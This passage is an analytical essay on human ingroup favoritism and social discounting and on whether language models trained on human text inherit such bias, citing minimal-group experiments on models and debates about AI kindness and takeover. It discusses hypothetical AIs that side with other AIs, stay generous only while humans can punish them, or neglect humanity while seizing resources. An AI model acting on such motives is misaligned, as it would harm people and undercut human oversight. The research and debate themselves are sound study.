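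What people give up also matters. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which participants paid more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own. If they had discounted the other person's welfare, they would have paid less. Discount curves estimated with money may therefore be a poor measure of how much people care about a stranger's suffering.

### People who discount less

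Some people donate a kidney to a stranger. If their concern for others declines less steeply with social distance than most people's, measures of social discounting should detect it. Kruti Vekaria and coauthors studied such donors in 2017, and *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) extended the work.

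This study used the imagined list of a hundred people to compare 217 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others with 58 ordinary adults. For those who had donated a kidney to a stranger, the estimates imply a $k$ of about a quarter of the ordinary adults', with an uncertainty range of about a tenth to two thirds. In the illustration above, cutting $k$ to a quarter would raise the amount for number 1 only from 71 to 74 dollars, but the amount for number 100 from 12.50 to 33 dollars. So these donors seem to differ from other people mainly in how they treat socially distant people.

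Liver donors and humanitarian aid workers also discounted less than ordinary adults, but heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors did not differ significantly from ordinary adults. People who had given a kidney to someone they had chosen, presumably often a friend or relative, discounted less too, so a flatter curve may reflect a general willingness to make sacrifices more than a special concern for strangers. The researchers measured discounting after people had donated, so the difference may also be a result of donating, which could have changed how donors saw others or themselves.

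The economist Benjamin Enke and coauthors have used surveys to study similar differences in the general population. They define moral universalism as the extent to which people show strangers the same altruism and trust as members of their own groups. To measure it, they ask people to divide hypothetical money between a stranger and a member of one of their own groups. Because respondents can't keep any of the money, the measure reflects how steeply their giving falls with social distance, not how generous they are to the people closest to them. Someone who would give up very little for anyone can therefore be more universalist than someone who is generous to strangers but far more generous to family.

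### A step or a shorter distance

There are two simple ways to add a group label to the curve. It could act as a step, so that people give every insider a fixed amount more than an equally close outsider:

$v = \dfrac{V}{1 + kN} + s$ for insiders

Or the label could make someone feel closer, which would lower $N$ without changing the curve. A label would then matter mainly when people know little else about the other person. Learning that a stranger supports your football club might make them feel closer, but learning the same about your best friend would probably change little, because you already know how close you are.

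On the second reading, sharing a minimal group reduces social distance only slightly. In the experiment by Vyas and colleagues, dictators gave insiders about 14 percent more than outsiders. On the illustrative curve, giving rises by the same proportion from rank 100 to about rank 85.

The school in Pasadena offers some evidence for this reading. Once the researchers took distance into account, girls gave no more to recipients of their own race. But a girl was about 1.6 times as likely to name someone of her own race as a friend as an otherwise similar girl of another race. Race therefore seems to have affected gifts by influencing who became close, and it had no detectable effect of its own. (Even before the researchers accounted for distance, sharing a race made no significant difference to gifts, so the effect through friendship was probably small.)

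In the anonymous condition at Harvard, students gave a nameless student from their dormitory slightly more than a named friend of a friend, and over 40 percent more than a named student at distance 4. The named students mostly lived in the same dormitory too, so a fixed bonus for sharing a dormitory can't explain the difference. Perhaps givers imagined someone fairly close to them when they knew only that the recipient lived in their dormitory, while an unfamiliar name made it obvious that they didn't know the recipient.

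Researchers sometimes create the step between ingroup and outgroup by splitting a ranking in two. Reimers and colleagues had each man rank six German parties from closest to most distant, then counted supporters of the nearest three as his ingroup and supporters of the other three as his outgroup. A gradual decline across the six parties would produce an average difference between these two groups.

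Closeness alone doesn't explain how much people give, though. *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* compared French and Chinese students in a dictator game with real recipients. The Chinese students were more generous to family members, but the two groups were equally generous to people outside the family at each social distance. Giving therefore seems to drop abruptly at the edge of the family, at least among the Chinese students. The simple hyperbola wasn't the best fit for either group's giving.

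Rivals are a more serious problem. The hyperbola approaches zero but never goes below it, so it can't describe people paying to hurt someone, and the model needs a separate term for hostility. Great social distance alone can't explain why the football and party supporters punished cooperative rivals, because they punished unaffiliated players much less, even though those players were presumably no closer to them than other strangers.

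A simple distance account also doesn't easily explain why favoritism shrank in experiments where the recipient didn't know the giver's group, because the giver had the same information about the recipient in both conditions. Closeness would have to depend partly on whether the recipient can recognize the giver as a fellow member. With that revision, treating a group label as a change in perceived distance fits neutral groups of strangers fairly well, but it fits families less well and fails for enemies.

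### Whether strangers get anything

The hyperbola never reaches zero because of its formula. No observations of giving to strangers support this, since even the most remote person on the imagined list is someone the participant might recognize. With the illustrative values, the formula predicts $1.47 for a person at rank 1,000 and about a seventh of a cent for one at rank one million. The rule from Pasadena instead levels off at a sixth of the money.

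The average gift to strangers in dictator games is clearly above zero, which fits the Pasadena rule better. But the strangers in the Pasadena experiment were girls at the same school, and over a third of the offers to them were zero. In Zurich, anonymous dictators kept everything 28 percent of the time. So for many people giving does fall to zero, at least when money is at stake.

The share of dictators who keep everything depends heavily on the circumstances. Most kept everything in the double-blind games that Hoffman and colleagues ran, but nobody did in a Zurich experiment after hearing where the recipient came from and what their hobbies were.

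## What the theories imply for an AI trained on human behavior

These findings are about people, but AI systems learn much of their behavior from people, so they might also favor their own group. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by humans (pretraining). They then adjust the model with feedback so that it acts as a helpful assistant (post-training). The consequences for humans would depend on whether the model acquires the disposition to favor its group or only the ability to imitate it, whom it includes in that group, and whether post-training changes whom it includes.

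### Imitation, inheritance and later training

A model that predicts text well has to be able to write as a Dortmund fan who shortchanges Schalke fans, and as a Schalke fan who does the reverse. This ability doesn't show that the model itself favors anyone, just as a novelist can write a convincing bigot without being one. Better evidence would be that the model favored the same group across tasks when nobody had given it a character to play.

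The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) argues that models inherit more than an ability to imitate. Human text is full of promises, accusations and excuses, and on this view a model can't learn to predict it without absorbing the norms behind them. The institute concedes that playing saints and villains equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. But it argues that post-training mostly selects among kinds of behavior the model has already learned, and that models inherit "all of us", including our habit of cutting corners under pressure. If so, they would presumably inherit both ingroup favoritism and the norms against prejudice that people write about.

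A model might inherit only weak favoritism. In about half of the observations by Böhm and colleagues, participants treated the two groups equally, so a model that copied a typical participant might show no bias. But people probably write more about feuds and wars than about strangers they treated fairly, so a model could learn a stronger bias from their writing than it would from their choices in the laboratory.

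A model that favored its own group might define that group as humans, all AI systems, copies of itself, or whoever is working with it on a task. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that AIs may not form a single group. He compares them to smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but who have little sense of belonging together and want different things.

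Post-training could change which group the model counts as its own, or it could change how the model treats humans whichever group they are in. Suppose that post-training adds $h$ to the weight on any human, where the earlier weights are $\alpha$ for insiders and $\gamma$ for outsiders. If the model classes humans as outsiders, their weight is $\gamma + h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, any $h$ above 0.2 would make the model treat humans better than its own insiders, so it could serve humans well even if it classes them as outsiders.

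Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, interpret their experiments in much this way. They attribute group bias to human data, and restraint toward humans to a separate norm that applies only when the model believes it is dealing with a human. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, suggest that training to defer to humans may explain why their models did not discount human majorities as they did other outgroups. Another possible explanation is that the models assumed unlabeled participants were human.

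The extra weight may not last. According to the Cosmos Institute, a little further training can remove the effects of post-training while leaving what the model learned from human text. If the model had classed humans as outsiders all along, their weight would then fall back to $\gamma$, so the boundary between insiders and outsiders could matter even while post-training hides it.

### Predictions from each account

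Researchers developed these theories of favoritism to explain human behavior. The predictions below are inferences from the theories, and they assume that an AI has inherited the disposition each theory describes.

| Account of favoritism | What would decide how the AI treats humans | When humans would lose out |
|---|---|---|
| People care more about insiders | Which group the AI takes as its own | It identifies with AIs |
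| People expect returns from their group | Whether humans can still repay or punish it | It no longer depends on humans |
| Generosity and hostility evolved together | Whether humans and AIs are rivals | They compete for control or resources |
| Concern falls with social distance | How close humans seem to it | Humans seem remote or very unlike it |

If group labels change how much people care about others, being classed as an outsider may be a moderate disadvantage. With the weights Chen and Li estimated, an AI that was better off than humans would care about two thirds as much for them if it classed them as outsiders as it would if it classed them as members of its own group. If it classed them as outsiders and thought they were better off than itself, it would pay a little to take money away from them.

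According to social identity theory, people compete hardest with groups they see as a relevant comparison. Developers and journalists constantly compare AI with human performance, so for an AI that identified with other AIs, humans would be the obvious group to compete with. But a label alone might have little effect. The Independents whom Kranton and colleagues placed on one side or the other treated outsiders much like insiders. An AI that merely knew it was an AI might do the same.

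On the expectation view, humans' power over the AI matters more than their group membership. People now decide which models to train, release and shut down, so a model has good reason to stay in good standing with them. In the earlier example, a lost reputation cost 500 dollars, so even a tiny chance of losing it made a 4-dollar gift worthwhile. If humans could impose a loss of only 5 dollars, that chance would have to exceed 80 percent. If the loss were below 4 dollars, the gift wouldn't be worthwhile even if discovery were certain. An AI that had learned generosity as a habit might continue anyway, at least until it had clear signs that humans no longer mattered.

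The same view gives an AI a reason to favor other AIs if it expects them to cooperate more reliably than humans do. Copies of one model may have an especially good reason, because they will often make the same choice in the same situation.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that most horses stopped being economically useful, and that the ones that remain are around because some people like them. The expectation view would predict no such kindness toward horses that are no longer useful. Humans would be safe with an AI that cared about them the way some people care about horses, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

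The evolutionary account applies least directly to language models. In Choi and Bowles's model, parochial altruists spread because winners killed losers and took their territory. Language models have no such history, but they could still learn from human text that loyal members fight for their side, and act on this if they came to see humans as rivals. Among the football fans, rivalry led people to withhold help but not to do more harm, so an AI with the same tendencies would more often neglect humans than attack them. Neglect could still be disastrous if AIs controlled most of the world's resources.

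Competition among AIs could also create some of the selection pressure that war creates in the model. If the systems that seize the most resources also build the most successors, any concern for humans that slows them down will become rarer with each generation. Some people who debate AI risk expect this unless AIs learn to coordinate early enough to stop it.

If social distance drives favoritism, an AI trained on human behavior may not treat all humans as one ingroup. It might treat the person it is talking to as close and everyone else as remote. On the hyperbola from the previous section, a person at rank one million gets almost nothing, and nearly all of humanity would be further away than that. An AI that followed this curve could be devoted to its users and indifferent to eight billion other people. Strangers would get much more under the rule from the Pasadena school, where giving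 levels off at a sixth of the money.

### Who "we" are in human text

One argument that an AI would count humans as its ingroup is based on the word "we". In human writing, "we" almost always refers to people, as in "we grow old" or "we worry about our children". A model that learns to continue such sentences learns to write as a member of the human group. If it also learns to favor that group, its favoritism benefits humans.

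"We" refers to whichever group the speaker belongs to, and a good language model has to learn this rule. Once developers teach the model that it is an AI, the same rule could lead it to use "we" for AIs. People also mostly use the word for groups much smaller than humanity, such as a family, a team or a country. The model may therefore learn to side with its own group, whatever that is, without learning that the group is humanity.

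Post-training can discourage a model from using "we" to include itself among humans. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a fault when an assistant uses "we" or "ours" to imply that it belongs to the human collective, because such signals change how much users trust it. If the argument from "we" is right, correcting this fault might also move the model out of the human group. But a model's choice of pronoun may be very weak evidence of whom it would help.

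A model trained on human text also learns how people see AIs. The economist Robin Hanson accuses those who worry about AI risk of "othering" AIs, or fearing them because they are different. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more prone to murder and theft, or to create a future without value. Hanson thinks both expectations are wrong. He argues that AIs will be fairly similar to us because developers will design them to fit into human roles under human laws, and that future humans will drift far from our values even without AI. On this view, any extra fear of AIs is arbitrary partiality toward our own group.

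Carlsmith accepts that the tension is real and shares some of the discomfort about trying to control what future minds will value. But he thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have humanlike values, and assumes without argument that laws will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the power. Fear of someone different is also sometimes justified, for example when that person likes to murder. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise deny siding with humans against AIs as such.

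This dispute is about how people should regard AIs, but it could also affect how AIs regard people, if AIs respond to outsiders as humans do. People cooperate less with groups from which they expect little cooperation, and are more willing to hurt groups they see as morally opposed to their own. A model that learned from human text that people see AIs as a threat would have some basis for reacting to people in both ways.

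### Whether AIs could inherit human kindness

Soares doubts that training will reproduce human kindness. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, or intentions that others could easily read, might have served the same purpose. Human kindness also has many specific features, such as how far people adopt another's aims, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating end it. Empathy may also depend on people understanding others with the same mental machinery they use for themselves. An AI with different machinery could respond very differently to similar training.

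Soares adds that even if an AI acquired something like kindness, it might not keep it after thinking it over. If it noticed that it was nice to people in front of its camera but not to people far away, it could resolve the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or to no one. A person who noticed their own steep social discounting would face the same choice, and the shape of the discounting curve gives no reason to choose the kinder option.

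*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to gratitude. Almost all birds and mammals care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. In humans, this probably depended on long childhoods, cooperative groups and grandparents who helped raise children. AIs are unlikely to share any of these conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be connected to the human preferences in its training data in a strange and complicated way, rather than simply copied from them.

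*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that a slight preference for human welfare wouldn't be enough. It imagines an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". That AI might grant wishes without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or its other preferences might lead it to edit humans into something it liked better. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they support the claim that an AI must care about humans in exactly the right way.

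Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this pessimism in the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). People care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and Christiano thinks humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on this. Humans are the only example so far of a smart mind, so it seems odd to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Training also gives AIs reasons to become kind, since they imitate people who are known to be kind and developers reward them for doing what people like.

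Christiano also argues that a long list of evolutionary accidents makes it less likely that humans are an extreme case. If ten unrelated accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have accidents of their own, and the more accidents there are, the more their effects should average out. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, and agreed that long training in situations where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

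Christiano's argument doesn't require an AI to see humans as insiders. In the notation used above, it requires only that $\gamma$ be slightly positive. Much of the human evidence is consistent with that, although even free kindness isn't universal. In one of Chen and Li's games, 45 percent of players declined to help an outsider at no cost to themselves. (Helping would have put the outsider ahead of them, which an all-powerful AI would have less reason to mind.)

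Soares replied that people aren't kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them become creatures that understand friendship. Christiano answered that ordinary people who see that someone dislikes their help will try to help in another way. Allocation games can't settle this disagreement, because recipients decide how to use the money they get. The games measure how much people give to others, but not whether people with the power to remake others would respect their wishes.

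Another participant in the debate granted that an AI might inherit some human kindness, but found little comfort in this. Humanity has produced people who preached to animals and people who denied that animals can suffer, and Gandhi and Hitler each drew millions of ordinary followers. How far people's kindness extends depends on where they draw the boundary of their group, and it can fall to zero outside it. An AI that could imitate any of these people might end up anywhere in the same range, depending on its circumstances.

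This seems right but incomplete. The experiments support it, since people's treatment of outsiders changed with need, rivalry and the prospect of working together. But the prospect of working together made people less biased, so the group boundary can also expand to include outsiders.

An AI might inherit cruelty as well. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human tendency to enjoy enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and said he objected only to the claim that it would be indifferent. He also thinks spite is less likely in AIs than in people, because it is hard to see how training would reward it.

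In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. He takes the concern about alien motives seriously but is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability. His main reason is that developers don't have to build AIs that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can. An AI with more limited aims could have a slightly wrong idea of whom to care about without reshaping the world to match it.

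### Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting

Steven Byrnes studies the brain's reward system for ideas about how to make future AIs safe. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces much of human compassion and spite. The circuit's effect depends on whether one sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about oneself:

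| | The other person isn't thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

The scheme is a hypothesis, but it would explain why researchers keep finding more than one motive in experiments. Sympathy resembles the extra care for insiders that Chen and Li measured. Approval resembles the concern for standing that Yamagishi emphasized, and it would weaken when the recipient can't recognize the giver as a fellow member. The bottom row matches the spite some people show toward rivals.

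Sympathy can fail in five ways. A person may come to see the sufferer as an enemy instead of a friend, pay no attention to them, not see them as a person, see them as unimportant, or wrongly believe that they are fine. People also have a motive to let sympathy fail. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so looking away, or finding a reason why the friend deserves it, brings relief. Sympathy can therefore fail without any hostility toward an outgroup.

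Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does, from a reward function that programmers write. Byrnes suggests giving it versions of sympathy and approval and leaving out the two drives aimed at enemies. That wouldn't guarantee that the AI cared about the right beings. Humans have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. These reliably respond to family members and never to bacteria, but many cases fall in between. An AI whose detectors missed humans might treat them as people treat bacteria, while one whose detectors were too sensitive might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

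Byrnes also worries that approval works only among equals. He is scrupulous about honesty, partly because a tempting lie makes him imagine being caught. A vastly more capable AI might know that nobody could catch it. But people also take pride in being honest when nobody would mind a lie, and some try to live up to the standards of a religious figure or even a cartoon character, who can do nothing for them in return. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but won't automatically. It is also uncertain whether the habit of guarding one's reputation, which Yamagishi describes, would survive such an imbalance.

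A language model might reproduce the effects of a friend-or-enemy setting without containing anything like Byrnes's circuit, because its training text describes people who have such a setting. That would again leave open whether the model is imitating people's favoritism or has inherited it.

### Does similarity produce empathy by default?

Nobody would have to program sympathy into an AI if empathy arose automatically toward similar beings. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that something like this automatic empathy arises in the brain. The brain can't experience the reward of every situation, so it learns to predict rewards from its internal representation of the world. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" have similar representations, so the brain applies its prediction that pain is bad to both. Evolution then adjusted this basic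 empathy, and in many cases reduced it.

On this account, empathy should increase with similarity, which fits the finding that people empathize more with members of their own group and with closely related species. People would learn coldness toward outgroups. Millidge cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first responded to the pain of both groups and then suppressed their response to the other side. An AI trained on human text might represent human experiences in much the same way as its own states, and so care about humans to some degree. But it would have no body and could run as many copies in a data center, which might keep its representations of itself and of humans separate.

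In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes responds with the example of tofu and feta. They look alike, and people eat both with a fork, but after tasting feta, nobody likes it just because they like tofu. Likewise, adults don't confuse eating tofu with watching a friend eat it. Only eating fills the stomach, so the brain learns to value the two separately.

A toy model shows where the two disagree. Let $P$ be 1 when someone is in pain, and let $S$ be 1 when that someone is oneself. The predicted reward is

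$r = aP + cPS$

If one's own pain has a reward of −10, $a + c$ must equal −10, but any split between $a$ and $c$ would fit. Millidge expects smooth generalization to make $a$ negative, perhaps −4, so that another person's pain also seems bad. Byrnes answers that another person's pain doesn't actually hurt the observer. Each time the observer sees someone else in pain, the observer's brain corrects its prediction, until $a$ is 0 and $c$ is −10.

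Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also thinks the overlap between representations may be an ingredient in whatever evolved mechanism produces empathy. But he objects that the overlap can't sustain empathy on its own, and his objection seems good unless something stops the brain from correcting its prediction.

One commenter suggested that the environment might do this. Among very social animals, especially the young, another's distress often means trouble for oneself, so the correct value of $a$ would be negative without any special mechanism. Byrnes replied that children do depend on their parents' well-being in this way, but they later become financially independent, and they drop plenty of other childhood habits once those habits stop being useful. The exchange repeats the disagreement over expected returns, since concern learned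 this way would last only as long as others' welfare affected one's own.

Humans currently have the parents' role for an AI, because people who dislike a model's answers during post-training rate them poorly, so human displeasure does predict low reward. What happens when the ratings stop may depend on whether the system is still learning. Byrnes's argument concerns brains, which update continually, so a model whose developers fix its parameters before release couldn't unlearn its concern for humans in this way. On his account, a system that kept learning from its own rewards could unlearn it, perhaps soon after human distress stopped affecting those rewards.

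## Language models in minimal-group experiments

Predictions about how an AI would treat its outgroup matter only if training on human text makes a model favor its own group. Researchers have begun to test this by giving models meaningless group labels, as Tajfel did with schoolboys. Many models favor the labeled ingroup, but the size of the effect depends on whether giving reduces their own payoff and on what they have seen other agents do. A few recent models split everything evenly.

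### Completing "We are" and "They are"

An early large study, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024), looked only at text. The researchers had 77 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a separate model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, 52 were more likely to write a positive sentence after "We are" than after "They are". Across these 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". In human writing from the web, of the kind developers use for pretraining, the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 percent.

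The bias depended heavily on the training text. Hu and colleagues trained some of the models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, and the two figures rose from 86 to 361 percent and from 83 to 550 percent. When they removed the positive "We are" sentences and the negative "They are" sentences from the posts before training, one small model ended up about as biased as it had been originally, or less biased. Models that developers had tuned to human preferences also tended to show less bias.

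These models, which include GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and the study measured the sentiment of sentences, not how a model would divide resources. A model that writes "We are a group of talented young people" may only be imitating a company's web page. The results show that models reproduce the tone in which people write about their own groups, but a model could do that without favoring any group of its own.

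### What a label does when giving is free, and when it isn't

Yujiao Chen (not the Chen of Chen and Li) tested allocation directly in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), using fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. In the basic setup, eight agents running on the same model belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log of about thirty entries showing what it had given and received, along with everyone's group.

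The agents then made a series of one-shot decisions, each in a separate call to the model with no memory of the others, so Chen could show or hide the labels and the log independently. Favoritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. The label effect is the favoritism that a visible label adds when the agent has no log, and the history effect is what the log adds when the labels are visible.

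Chen ran the experiment in two versions. In the free version, agents could only divide the ten points between the two others, as Tajfel's boys did. In the costly version, they could also keep points for themselves. These are the results for ten of the models, in points out of ten:

| Model | Label effect, free | History effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
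| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

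When gpt-5.6-terra could not keep any points for itself, it gave nearly all ten to the insider based only on a label. When it could keep points, its label effect fell from 9.57 to 2.25. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when they could not keep any. The effect fell in all twelve when they could, from a median of about 6.6 to about 2.1.

Chen changed the free-choice prompt one phrase at a time. When Chen deleted a sentence telling agents they would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from over half to a quarter. When agents could keep points, these splits disappeared. Chen suggests that a free choice encourages the model to act out its group membership. Gerard and Hoyt suspected much the same about the boys in Tajfel's experiments.

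Part of the fall, however, occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. An agent that keeps eight points can't favor an insider by more than two, and agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. In the test of different phrasings, agents that could keep points kept about four and had a label effect of about 2.6. If they divided the other six points with that gap, the insider got about 4.3 and the outsider 1.7, which is still quite lopsided. The gap is also large by human standards. The dictators in the experiment by Vyas and colleagues gave insiders only 48 cents more out of ten euros, though they dealt with one recipient at a time.

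"Costly" also means less for a model than for a person, because the model gives up points that are worth nothing outside the prompt, while Chen and Li's participants gave up money they could have spent. The option to keep points gives the model another use for them, and it may affect the model's choices mainly by making the task look less like an experiment about groups.

### What ten rounds of history add

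In the costly version, the log usually had a larger effect than the label. The history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It generally grew with the number of rounds, although for gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-5.6-luna it was close to its maximum after two. It also extended to newcomers who had a group label but hadn't interacted with anyone.

But this effect probably reflects generosity as well as partiality. With nearly all the models, agents that had seen a log kept at most 2.8 points, so they had more to give to everyone. Suppose an agent always gives the insider 80 percent of what it gives away. If it gives away three points, the insider gets 1.8 more than the outsider, and if it gives away all ten, the insider gets 6 more. The history effect would then be 4.2 points even though the agent was no more partial than before. Something like this may explain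 much of the result for gpt-5.6-terra, which gave nearly everything to the insider in the free version before it had any history.

Agents could also recognize individuals by name. When Chen hid the labels in the final decision, many agents still favored insiders, because they could look up the insiders' names in the log. When the labels were hidden and the same candidates had new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

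Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, interprets similar behavior as a bias that models absorbed from human text. In Lee's simulations, twenty agents from two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon, interacted for 500 turns. On each turn an agent could compliment, cooperate with, criticize or gossip to another agent, offer it an alliance, or respond neutrally. All six models, which were small and open, favored insiders when the labels were visible, and none did when Lee hid them. (Using Tajfel-style matrices, Wang and colleagues also found that agents favored an arbitrary ingroup.)

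Lee's agents mostly directed warm actions toward insiders and neutral ones toward outsiders. Visible labels didn't make them criticize or gossip more. Weisel and Böhm's football fans treated their rivals much the same way.

Lee's results don't show how much of this favoritism came from the label itself. Each agent's prompt included its current trust in every other agent, and friendly actions raised that trust, so a slight initial preference could have reinforced itself over hundreds of turns. When Lee limited how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances, the average trust gap shrank somewhat for all six models. This resembles the drop in Chen's costly version, but limiting friendly actions would slow the growth of trust in any case.

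### Scripted histories

The most informative part of Chen's study replaced the real log with a script, so that Chen decided what each agent had seen. In the final decision agents could keep points, and the two candidates appeared by name without group labels. This is how far agents favored the insider under four of the scripts:

| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other group | Groups favor themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
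|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

In all 18 models, favoritism was at most 1.6 points after a history of even splits, and negative after a history in which the agent's own group had favored the other group. Greater generosity can't explain the change of sign. Models reproducing Tajfel's result from their training data can't explain it either because, as Chen points out, a model reproducing the theory wouldn't favor the outgroup just because its own group had done so.

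In the last column, an individual's past behavior conflicts with that of the groups. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest favored the stingy insider.

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they have observed and have no fixed disposition to favor their group. They use group labels to extend that behavior to strangers, but stop following it with individuals whose record they can track.

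Chen tested this account by having two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. On most models, the agent then stopped giving much even to insiders who hadn't mistreated it. An apology or returning the points helped, but a public reprimand from the rest of the group helped most. On gpt-5.6-terra, later favoritism toward insiders was 2.3 points if nothing was done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. This is consistent with agents following what their group seems to approve of.

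Another failed prediction was that agents would become more generous to the other insiders after one insider won a tournament and shared the prize with the group. Chen's explanation is that one act changes a person's reputation, but establishing a norm takes repeated behavior. This is plausible, but Chen offered it only after seeing the result.

### The models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism after playing with copies of themselves. Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models favor equal splits in dictator-style games, and estimated that models show stronger inequality aversion than people typically do in experiments. They also found that reframing the choice in the prompt can shift these preferences.

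The three models looked equally impartial in live play, but they reacted differently to the script in which each group favors itself. Astra favored the insider by 5.61 points and Sonnet by 5.74, about as much as models that had shown favoritism all along. In live play, every copy of Astra had opened with an even split, so the copies saw only even splits. A developer who tested Astra only with other copies of Astra would conclude that it was impartial, and might not expect it to favor insiders when other agents favored their own group.

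Opus favored the insider by only 0.83 points under the same script, but gave the outsider 3.23 points more when its own group favored the other side. It copied generosity toward outsiders much more readily than favoritism toward insiders. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. Such a reluctance is also a disposition, so conformity can't fully explain every model's choices.

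### Copying the group or repaying it

Agents might also have been repaying favors. When members of each group favor one another, an agent receives more from insiders than from outsiders, so an agent that rewards generosity will favor insiders even if group norms don't influence it. If it also predicts that other insiders will be generous, it will favor strangers who carry its group's label. This explanation is close to Yamagishi's theory of bounded generalized reciprocity.

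Two further scripts help separate the explanations. One showed agents only their own past choices, which had favored insiders, and the other showed them only what everyone else had done. Fourteen of the 18 models favored insiders by at least 4.5 points when shown only their own choices. These agents had no record of gifts to repay, so they seem to have been copying the pattern of their own earlier choices.

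Astra, by contrast, favored insiders by only 0.23 points after seeing its own choices, but by 4.96 after seeing others' choices. It also strongly preferred the generous outsider to the stingy insider. Chen calls Astra a pure conformist, but repaying generosity explains its behavior about equally well. The same is true of Sonnet, to a lesser degree.

Conformity also doesn't explain how the favoritism started. When live play began, agents had no behavior to copy, and only the labels distinguished insiders from outsiders. In the models that took sides, the label must have produced the first unequal splits, which agents then saw and repeated. The label effect of about two points is therefore easy to underrate, because it may have created much of the history that later had a larger effect. Most of these models do seem to mildly favor their own group, though what they observe can easily outweigh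 that tendency.

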